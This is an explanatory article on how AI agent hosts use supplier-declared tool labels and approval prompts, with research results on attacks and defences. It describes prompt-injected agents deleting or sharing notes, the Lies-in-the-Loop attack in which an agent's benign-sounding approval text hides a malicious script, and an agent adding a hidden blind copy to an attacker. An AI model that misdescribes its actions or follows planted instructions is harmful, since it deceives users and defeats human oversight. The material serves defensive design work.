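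However, the 5.4% covers only tools that the extractor flagged, and the extractor missed 83% of destructive tools. Some of the missed tools also carry safe labels, and including them raises the share across all 41 hosts to at least 10.6%. This is a minimum because the extractor never found about half of the missed tools at all, so the researchers had no hints for them. They assumed these tools were unlabelled, so the host would prompt.

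The drawback is many more prompts for harmless tools. Among pairs in which the extractor had flagged a tool that turned out not to be destructive, the share that leads to a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. These figures cover only harmless tools that look dangerous, usually because of a word in their name, and count each tool once however often an agent calls it, so they don't show how many extra prompts a user would see in a day. An unlabelled `list_notes` would also lead to prompts, and agents call such tools constantly.

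Requiring servers to refuse whenever they can't reach a person would be even safer, since no destructive call would run without approval. But it would hardly be practical, because 71.0% of the pairs with applications would end in a refusal. Some refusals would come after the user had approved the call in the host, since the server can't detect that approval.

### When skipping a prompt pays

Whether a host should believe a safe label depends on what a prompt would achieve. Suppose a tool is marked read-only, and let:

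- *p* be the chance that the declaration is understated
- *h* be the chance that, if it is, this call does harm
- *c* be the chance that a person who sees the prompt notices and refuses
- *L* be the loss if nobody does
- *k* be the cost of asking

Asking prevents an expected loss of *p* × *h* × *c* × *L*, so skipping the prompt pays when

*p* × *h* × *c* × *L* < *k*.

The following numbers are invented to show how the rule works. Five seconds of a person's time, at 36 euros an hour, costs 5 cents.

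| | Personal notes | Company database |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration understated (*p*) | 2% | 2% |
| Call does harm (*h*) | 1% | 1% |
| Person catches it (*c*) | 25% | 25% |
| Loss (*L*) | €500 | €50,000 |
| Expected loss prevented by asking | 2.5 cents | €2.50 |
| Cost of asking (*k*) | 5 cents | 5 cents |
| Better choice | skip | ask |

Both tools have the same label and the same chance of being mislabelled, but the better choice differs because of what the user could lose. The hints don't cover potential losses, so a host that skips the prompt for every tool labelled read-only will choose wrongly for some of them. The host needs another way to identify valuable data, such as a setting where the company marks its main database.

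*c* may be lower than 25%, as it was in the Anthropic test described earlier, especially after many prompts. It could be close to zero if the prompt merely repeats the false label. A low *c* makes each prompt less valuable, so the calculation favours skipping the prompt, but the call is no safer as a result. For the company database, a technical limit would be better than either prompting or skipping the prompt.

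Besides taking time, prompts use up attention that users may need for a later prompt. Suppose fifty needless prompts lower the chance that a user catches a mistaken deletion from 25% to 10%, and there is a 1% chance that such a deletion comes up and costs €500. The added expected loss is 0.01 × 0.15 × €500, or 75 cents, which is 1.5 cents per needless prompt.

### Why an average fails against a deceiver

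The calculation treats *p* as a known error rate, one that researchers might measure by checking a large sample of tools. This works when labels are wrong by mistake, but not when a supplier picks the label to avoid the prompt.

A thief who mislabels a tool controls the other quantities too. Suppose that one in 1,000 tools labeled read-only comes from a thief and steals something worth €5,000 on its first call. With the same 25% chance of being caught, asking about a tool's first call prevents an expected loss of 0.001 × 1 × 0.25 × €5,000, or €1.25. That is fifty times the figure for honest mistakes in personal notes, although false labels from thieves are twenty times rarer. The thief can also write a reassuring title and description, which would lower the chance of being caught.

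A read-only label is, if anything, slight evidence against a tool. If honest suppliers mark half of their tools read-only and thieves mark all of theirs, the label doubles the odds that a tool comes from a thief, though those odds may still be tiny.

A measured error rate could also go out of date once hosts relied on it. Today, a thief gains nothing from falsely labeling a tool read-only on the 32 hosts that run every tool without prompting. If those hosts began to prompt for everything except read-only tools, a false label would let a thief avoid the prompt, and the share of false labels would probably rise.

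The Model Context Protocol blog concludes that a `readOnlyHint` from an untrusted server "isn't actionable". Knowing how often annotations are wrong is enough for a host to rely on them only where attackers are unlikely, as on a company's own servers.

However, the blog reports that most clients treat installing a server as a sign that the user trusts it, and make no finer distinction. Someone who installs a server after reading a friendly description has little evidence about its supplier. A registry could provide more evidence. Stacklok's *tool annotations are becoming the risk vocabulary for agentic systems* says the company verifies that each server in its registry was built from the expected source code, and describes checking the annotations against that code as the natural next step.

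### Hints that can only add prompts

A host can protect itself from tools falsely labeled as safe by letting an untrusted server's hints add prompts but never remove them. The host first determines whether it would prompt the user if the tool had no hints. If it would, it does so regardless of the hints. If it wouldn't, a hint such as `destructiveHint: true` can still trigger a prompt.

How much the rule helps depends on what the host does without hints:

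- If it asks about every unlabelled tool, as the protocol's defaults suggest, the hints have nothing to add. The rule then amounts to Hosmer's proposal to ignore untrusted hints.
- If it asks about nothing, like most of the hosts in the study, the rule adds a prompt for tools marked destructive. But only an estimated 20% of destructive tools have that label and no other confirmation, while 70% have neither, so most destructive calls would still run unasked.
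- If it asks about some calls on the basis of its own evidence, such as the arguments or the tool's name, the hints can fill gaps. This is where the rule is most useful. A tool called `tidy` may look harmless until its supplier admits that it deletes things.

The rule burdens the first kind of host much more than the second. Suppose an agent makes 40 calls to an untrusted notes server, and 36 of them only read. A cautious host that followed the rule would prompt the user 40 times, but only four times if it believed the labels. At 5 cents each, the 36 extra prompts would cost €1.80, and the user may have stopped reading by the last few.

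People will probably look for a way around the prompts, and the easiest is to turn them off. A better way is to let the user approve `list_notes` once for the session, as both Codex and VS Code allow. The host then stops prompting because of the user's decision, not the supplier's claim. But the user usually knows no more about the code than the host does, so the approval is only as good as the user's reasons for trusting the supplier.

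Adding prompts can also do harm. A dishonest supplier could mark every tool as destructive so that the user tires of the prompts and chooses "always allow". The host could withhold that option for tools marked destructive, but users of honest suppliers' tools would then see more prompts too.

### Checking hints against other signals

The asymmetric rule may seem wasteful, since it discards labels that are mostly true. The Model Context Protocol blog argues that hints don't have to be perfectly trustworthy if a policy engine compares them with other signals. For a tool marked read-only, the engine could check whether:

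- the tool's name contains a word such as "delete"
- the arguments contain an SQL statement that writes
- an earlier call to the tool changed a file
- the server runs in a sandbox that blocks writing

Any of the first three would be a reason to ask despite the label, and the fourth would be a reason to believe it. If such checks exposed four out of five false labels (again an invented number), the chance that an accepted label is understated would fall from 2% to about 0.4%, and the expected loss from skipping a prompt would fall in proportion. For the company database in the table above, asking would then be worth €0.50 instead of €2.50. That is still more than the €0.05 cost of a prompt, but the case for asking is much weaker.

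This works only if the signals don't all fail together. The name, the description and the hints come from the same supplier, so a malicious supplier can make them agree. An honest author who copies a template can copy the same mistake into all three. The supplier has much less control over the arguments, which the model writes, and over the operating system's record of file changes on the user's machine. These two signals reveal less about a remote server, because the host can't see what changes there.

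## Writing the description that a person approves

When a host stops a call to ask the user about it, the text on the screen usually has several authors. A prompt for a `delete_note` call might contain these parts:

| Part | Example | Author | Who could make it false or misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool name and title | "Delete note" | the supplier | the supplier |
| Hints | "doesn't delete or overwrite data" | the supplier | the supplier |
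| Explanation | "Clearing out an old draft" | the agent | the agent, or an attacker whose planted instruction it follows |
| Arguments | `n-4471` | the agent | the agent can bury part of a long value, but the host can copy the real value from the call |
| Looked-up details | "tax records 2025" | the notes server | the supplier, or whoever titled the note |
| Template and risk line | "This may delete data" | the host's developer | the developer, by mistake |

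The host can show the exact arguments because it holds the call it is about to forward. The arguments are often hard to understand, though, and some hosts show little else. In Spring AI Community's *hitl architecture*, the default question is `Run '{toolName}' with arguments {args}?`. A tool's approval policy can replace this text, so the person who writes the policy may also write the question.

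With elicitation, the server writes the whole question. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, tested this with MCP's Python development kit. A message padded with 400 blank characters reached the client unchanged, and if the client displayed it as received, the padding could push the important part off the screen. In another test, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical questions, and both payments went through after the client accepted. The specification already directs sensitive questions to a separate mode that bypasses the client.

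As of March 2026, no client showed hints in its approval prompts, according to Model Context Protocol, and it is unclear whether this has changed. Yao and colleagues' survey of 41 hosts, published in November, recorded whether each host asks for approval, but not what its prompts contain.

### Two calls, four prompts each

Suppose the user asks the agent to clear out old drafts, and a planted instruction leads it to delete the note "tax records 2025" in one session and to share it in another. Both tools' declarations understate their effects. `delete_note` still carries `destructiveHint: false` from when it moved notes to a trash folder. The developer of `share_note` considered only its effect on the notes database and marked it read-only and closed-world. The host asks the user to approve every call, so the false labels affect only the wording of the request.

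| Source of the text | Prompt for `delete_note` | Prompt for `share_note` |
|---|---|---|
| Raw mechanics | Run `delete_note` with `{"note_id": "n-4471"}`? | Run `share_note` with `{"note_id": "n-4471", "email": "pat@example.com"}`? |
| The agent's narration | Clear out one of your old drafts? | Save a backup copy of your draft? |
| Hints plus arguments | Run `delete_note` on note n-4471? This doesn't delete or overwrite data. | Run `share_note` on note n-4471 with pat@example.com? This changes nothing and doesn't contact outside systems. |
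| Checked or enforced effects | Run `delete_note` on note n-4471, "tax records 2025"? This tool can delete notes. | Run `share_note` on note n-4471, "tax records 2025", with pat@example.com? This tool can send email. It can't change or delete notes. |

The raw prompts contain nothing false, and errors in the labels can't affect them because they don't use the labels. A user who reads the `share_note` prompt may wonder who Pat is, but can't tell from the identifier n-4471 that the agent has picked the wrong note.

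The narrated prompts are false, and they match what the user expects to see. Correct labels wouldn't help, because the agent's text replaces them.

For `delete_note`, the prompt built from hints is probably worse than the raw one. The tool's name seems to conflict with its false label, but a user who knows that many services keep deleted items in a trash folder can easily reconcile the two and think a permanent deletion is recoverable. For `share_note`, the email address contradicts the label, so an attentive user might notice the problem. If the labels were correct, the `delete_note` prompt would warn that the tool may delete or overwrite data.

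The prompts in the last row don't depend on the supplier's labels. A compiler could have found the `delete` and `send` effects in the code, and a restricted database account could prevent `share_note` from changing notes. But the note's title still comes from the server's data, and neither a compiler nor a database account can show whether a backup exists. A `send` effect covers any email, so it doesn't prove that `share_note` sends only this note, or only to Pat.

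### When the agent describes its own action

Coding agents often describe their own actions in the approval prompt. In *What You Approve Is What Executes*, Weng (2026) examines Lies-in-the-Loop, an attack published by the security company Checkmarx in 2025 that exploits this practice. In one of Weng's examples, the agent asks to "Apply the recommended editor settings", but the command decodes a hidden instruction, downloads a script from an attacker's website and runs it.

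Weng proposes a property called consent integrity, which has four conditions:

1. Trusted software produces the description from the real action, not from the agent's account of it.
2. The description includes every security-relevant fact, such as a deletion or a network destination.
3. The agent can't alter the prompt or answer it.
4. The system executes only the action that the person approved.

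No program can work out the effects of every command, so the second condition is an ideal. When the software can't classify an action, Weng's practical version requires it to mark the action "uninspectable" instead of presenting it as safe.

The prototype reads commands and the local scripts they call, so it can inspect `setup.py` in the earlier example `python3 setup.py`. On 1,330 commands from a public catalogue of ways to abuse ordinary programs, it identified a specific danger in 405, marked 792 as uninspectable and passed 133 (10.0%) without a warning. All 133 used a program on its list of trusted tools. It also marked 87.0% of 28,798 examples of normal usage as uninspectable, mostly because the program wasn't on that list.

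The uninspectable label therefore appeared on 59.5% of the abusive commands and on a larger share of the normal ones. The two collections differ, and neither shows how often people run each command, but a user who saw this label would learn almost nothing from it. A longer list of trusted tools would reduce these warnings and let more abuses through. Weng didn't build the parts that intercept every action and protect the prompt from the agent, and ran the tests without human participants.

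### The effect descriptor

Kodathala and colleagues built a more complete approval system, called ASU (Agent Step-Up), to test which safeguards matter. It converts each call into an effect descriptor, a record in a fixed format. A simplified descriptor for the `share_note` call could look like this:

```json
{
  "tool": "share_note",
  "effect_class": "send",
  "arguments": {
    "email": "pat@example.com",
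    "note_id": "n-4471"
  },
  "targets": ["pat@example.com"],
  "session": "s-12",
  "expires": "2026-11-20T10:05:00Z"
}
```

The full descriptor also includes the type of each argument and the identities of the user and the agent, but not the agent's explanation. Before creating the descriptor, the system puts the arguments into a standard form, for example by converting email addresses to lower case and making file paths absolute.

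The system then computes a digest, a short fingerprint of the descriptor:

h = SHA-256(JCS(Δ))

Δ is the descriptor. JCS is a standard way of writing JSON so that the same content always produces the same text, and SHA-256 is a hash function. Changing one character of Pat's address would change the digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two descriptors with the same digest.

An approval then works as follows:

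1. The agent sends the call to a gateway, a program on a separate computer that the agent can't control.
2. The gateway creates and stores the descriptor, and its policy determines whether the call needs approval.
3. If it does, the gateway produces an approval card from the descriptor and displays it on the user's phone.
4. If the user approves, a passkey on the phone signs a message that contains the digest and a number used only once.
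5. The gateway checks the signature and executes the stored call. If the agent has submitted different arguments in the meantime, the gateway refuses them.

### What the user sees, what the phone signs and what runs

An approval can fail even if the user reads carefully, because the call shown on the screen, the call the phone signs and the call the system executes may differ.

The display can differ from what the user signs. A sample card for Google's payments protocol, AP2, shows a name chosen by the merchant, but the payment is bound to a separate merchant identifier, so two merchants can look the same on the card. ASU has a related weakness because a passkey signs a message without displaying it. An attacker who controlled the approval page could show one call and obtain a signature for another.

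Other systems let the call change after approval. The agent frameworks LangGraph and Agno execute whatever arguments are in the saved state when the agent resumes, so anyone who can alter that state can replace Pat's address after the user has approved it. Kodathala and colleagues could measure protection against this substitution in eight approval mechanisms. Three resisted it, one partly resisted it and four failed.

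A legitimate edit can cause the same problem. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, LangChain lets a user change an action's parameters before approving it. If the user corrects the recipient, the host needs to bind the approval to the corrected call, not the one the agent proposed.

Binding the approval to a digest prevents substitution, but it doesn't help if the user approves a misleading description. In the main example from Kodathala and colleagues, the user asks the agent to email a report to their boss. The agent adds a blind copy to an attacker's address but omits it from an otherwise accurate description of the email. The researchers gave this request to 15 language models acting as approvers. All 15 approved it when they saw only the agent's description, and one explained, "The action matches the user's request exactly". They all refused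 when they saw the gateway's card, which lists both recipients in its title.

The card has six rules to prevent other forms of deception:

- It puts text values in quotation marks and shows types, so the word "true" looks different from the logical value true.
- It makes invisible characters visible and shortens long values, with an option to expand them.
- It keeps argument names away from its own labels, so an argument named "Verified by client" can't pass for a statement by the system.
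- It lists every recipient, account, web address and file path as a target.
- It flags commands that contain program code.
- It collapses the agent's explanation and marks it as untrusted.

### How well the card worked

No human subjects took part in the evaluation. Kodathala and colleagues used simulated approvers, which follow fixed rules, and language models.

One experiment used 609 pairs, each combining an ordinary task from the AgentDojo benchmark with an injected attack. The agent requested the attacker's action while claiming to do what the user had asked. A simulated approver compared whatever it saw with the call the user's task required.

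| Approver | Agent's description | Card with the agent's explanation | Card without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the call with the task | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Believes the agent's text | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.05 |

The figures are the shares of attacks that succeeded. The fall from 0.54 to 0.03 is a best case, because the comparing approver checks every field and never gets tired. The remaining 0.03 comes from actions that the policy allows without approval, such as fetching a web page. The card did not help an approver that believed the agent's text until the researchers removed the explanation.

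The language models responded to the card much more like the comparing approver. Each of the 15 models judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that resembled attacks, several times and in several formats. They caught 30% of the attacks when they read the agent's description and 98% when they read the card. With the card, they did worst on attacks that replaced a value with a plausible alternative, catching 88% of them. Removing the agent's explanation made little difference, so these models apparently read the trusted fields when they had them.

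With the card, the models also refused 16% of the harmless requests, compared with none when they saw only the agent's description. Most of these refusals resulted from the test materials, which contained placeholders such as `<report placeholder>` instead of real documents. The models cited a placeholder as the reason for 88 of the 103 refusals, and without those the rate would be about 2%. Even if every refused attack that mentioned a placeholder counted as a miss, the models would still have caught 92% of the attacks.

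Separate tests covered what happens after approval. The attacks changed the arguments, reused an old approval or extended a standing approval to a new recipient. They always succeeded against approvals that weren't tied to a call, and never against ASU. Using the phone made no measurable difference compared with a trusted card on the agent's own computer, as expected, because no experiment let the attacker control that computer's display.

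Even with limits on how many requests the agent could send, an attacker who kept asking still eventually got approval in 45% to 60% of trials. The approver was simulated, and the researchers chose how often it missed details, so these figures aren't estimates for people. The simulated attackers also used only one technique at a time, while a real attacker could combine several.

Kodathala and colleagues used a program called Tamarin to prove that an executed call must be one the user approved. The proof assumes that the user decides from the card's trusted fields and not from the agent's explanation. Without this assumption, Tamarin finds an attack in which the agent describes a payment of 5 to Alice while requesting one of 500 to an attacker. The proof can't show whether real users decide this way. In *Are You Sure?*, Hossain and colleagues cite Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) as evidence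 that people rarely notice when a compromised agent deceives them.

### Proof of the call is not proof of the effect

An effect descriptor establishes which call the user approved. Despite its name, it doesn't establish what the tool will do.

Suppose the user wants to send the tax records to Pat, their accountant. The card shows the right note and address, the phone signs the digest, and the gateway executes exactly that call. If the notes server also sends a copy to an advertising company, every field in the descriptor is still correct. The signature proves that the user approved `share_note` with these arguments, but not that they approved the extra copy or even knew about it.

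The descriptor has a field for the class of effect, such as `read`, `delete` or `send`, but the gateway fills it from a policy that assigns a class to each tool, and doesn't observe what the tool does. If an administrator wrote that policy by copying the supplier's labels, a tool falsely marked as read-only would appear on the card as `read`. The experiments couldn't have exposed a falsely labelled tool, because they used mock resources whose effects the researchers controlled.

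Other systems compare the approval with the result. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes EffectMatch, which binds the approval to a list of permitted changes and of things that must stay the same. For `share_note`, the list could allow one email to Pat and require every note to remain unchanged. EffectMatch could then catch a hidden deletion if it could see the notes, but it couldn't catch a copy that a remote server sent to an advertiser. Somebody also has to write the list, and the researchers wrote the ones for their experiments by hand.

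*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system for coding agents in which a language model decides whether to approve commands. The model receives the command and a report of its effects, and if it approves, the system keeps the resulting state. This gives the approver evidence of what happened instead of a prediction, but it works only for effects that the system can observe and hold back. It doesn't work for an email that is sent before the approver reads the report.

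### What a declaration can add

The descriptor records a call without explaining it, but the host can use the supplier's declaration to tell the user what the call might do. For example, a user can't tell what `tidy {"id": "n-4471"}` will do, but if the supplier has marked the tool as destructive, the host can warn that the call may delete or overwrite data.

A host could also include the hints in the descriptor before computing the digest, which ASU doesn't appear to do. As with a pinned definition, a changed hint would make the host ask again. The record would also include what the supplier had claimed when the user approved the call. If `delete_note` later turned out to destroy notes despite its label, the user could show that the claim was false, which might help in a dispute with the supplier but wouldn't restore the note.

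Declarations still can't include details of a particular call, such as the note's title. Signing a hint also doesn't make it true, and a signed card with the words "doesn't delete data" might be more dangerous than an unsigned one, because the user may take the signature as evidence that the claim is true.

### Wording that shows where the information came from

The prompt should let the user distinguish between what the supplier claims, what somebody has checked and what a technical limit prevents. "The database blocks this tool from changing notes" describes a technical limit and justifies much more confidence than "The supplier says this only reads notes", which is a claim. If the prompt labels both "read-only", the user can't tell them apart.

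| What the host knows | Misleading wording | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier set `readOnlyHint: true` | This only reads your notes. | The supplier says this only reads your notes. |
| The supplier set no hints | No destructive effects declared. | The supplier hasn't said whether this deletes data. |
| The supplier set `destructiveHint: true` | This may modify notes. | This may delete or overwrite notes. |
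| The database account can only read notes | The supplier says this only reads your notes. | The database blocks this tool from changing notes. |

"No destructive effects declared" is literally true of an unlabelled tool, but most people would read it as reassurance. Leaving the line out can have the same effect. If a host shows a red warning for tools marked as destructive and nothing for unlabelled ones, users will learn to treat the missing warning as a sign of safety. *Shall We Approve?* addresses a similar mistake by instructing its model approver not to treat the absence of an observed network effect as proof of safety.

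The host should also describe the worst effect the declaration allows. "May modify notes" covers everything from adding a tag to deleting the whole collection, and users will probably think of something mild. The host can be more specific when it has evidence about the particular call. For example, if `run_query` uses a database account that can't write, the prompt doesn't need to warn about deletion. But describing the worst declared effect doesn't protect users if the declaration understates what the tool can do.

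Attribution matters less for warnings than for reassurance. If a supplier admits that its tool deletes data, the host can usually repeat this without "the supplier says", since suppliers have little reason to invent it. But the host can still give a false warning if it misreads the label. For its directory, OpenAI tells suppliers to mark irreversible actions as destructive, so a host that turned the label on `share_note` into "may delete data" would be wrong. "May delete data or be hard to undo" covers both meanings but is vaguer.

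For a supplier the user knows nothing about, even an attributed reassurance may do more harm than good. The user has no way to judge the claim and may remember only the comforting part. The host can leave it out and use the protocol's defaults, which is how Hosmer's rule of ignoring untrusted hints would apply to wording. The prompt for the mislabelled `delete_note` could then be:

```text
Run delete_note on note n-4471?
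Title, according to the notes server: "tax records 2025"
Your request: "clear out my old drafts"
This may delete the note permanently.
```

The line with the user's request comes from the design that Hossain and colleagues tested, which quotes the original instruction next to the pending action. The user can compare the two without relying on memory, and neither the agent nor the supplier writes the line. The description leaves out the agent's explanation, but a host can include it at the end, behind a control that the user has to open.

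### The cost of careful wording

Prompts that follow these rules are longer, and many will look alike. If half of a user's tools have no hints, half of the prompts may warn that the tool could change, delete or send data. Users would soon stop reading the warning, for the same reason that Weng's uninspectable label conveys so little. The best remedy is better information about the tools. Until then, the host can start each prompt with the details that differ from call to call, such as the note's title or the recipient, and put the general warning after them.

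It can also leave out hints that don't affect the decision, such as `idempotentHint`, which matters only for repeated calls.

Hossain and colleagues measured what more informative prompts cost. The prompts that reduced unsafe approvals in their study also took people more time and effort:

| Prompt | Median decision time | Correct answers about the action | Workload score | Harmless requests approved |
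|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 16.3 s | 57.1% | 27.3 | 91.7% |
| Exact arguments | 23.4 s | 67.9% | 31.6 | 90.0% |
| Arguments, instructions and full log | 38.6 s | 76.7% | 44.3 | 87.5% |
| The same facts with a consequence statement | 33.2 s | 81.7% | 43.0 | 85.8% |

Adding the consequence statement to the log made the prompt faster to use, although the statement added no new facts. So the time a prompt takes depends on more than its length, and a clear sentence can save the user from working out the consequence. The statement didn't help when a violation depended on several earlier steps. People approved 7 of 30 such violations with or without it.

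These results allow a rough estimate of when the extra time is worthwhile. Compared with the short description, the prompt with the consequence statement took 16.9 seconds longer, which costs about 17 cents at the 36 euros an hour used earlier. It lowered the share of unsafe requests that people approved by 30.8 percentage points. If *q* is the chance that a call is harmful in a way the prompt would reveal, and *L* is the loss, the longer prompt pays when

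*q* × *L* × 0.308 > €0.17.

The threshold is about one harmful call in 900 for a loss of €500, and about one in 90,000 for a loss of €50,000. The true thresholds are probably less favourable to long prompts, because half of the requests in the study were malicious, and people who rarely see an attack are likely to be less attentive.

The estimate also depends on the prompt being correct. In the study, the consequence statements came from a record of what the agent had done, not from suppliers' labels, and the participants never saw a false one. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong summary could make people trust the prompt too much, and propose testing this next.

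No published study appears to have tested whether supplier-declared effect labels change what people approve, or whether adding "the supplier says" makes people more careful. An experiment could show one group the false claim "only reads your notes", a second group the same claim attributed to the supplier, and a third group no claim. If the second group approved as many harmful calls as the first, attribution would be a poor safeguard, and hosts would do better to leave unverified reassurance out of their approval prompts.
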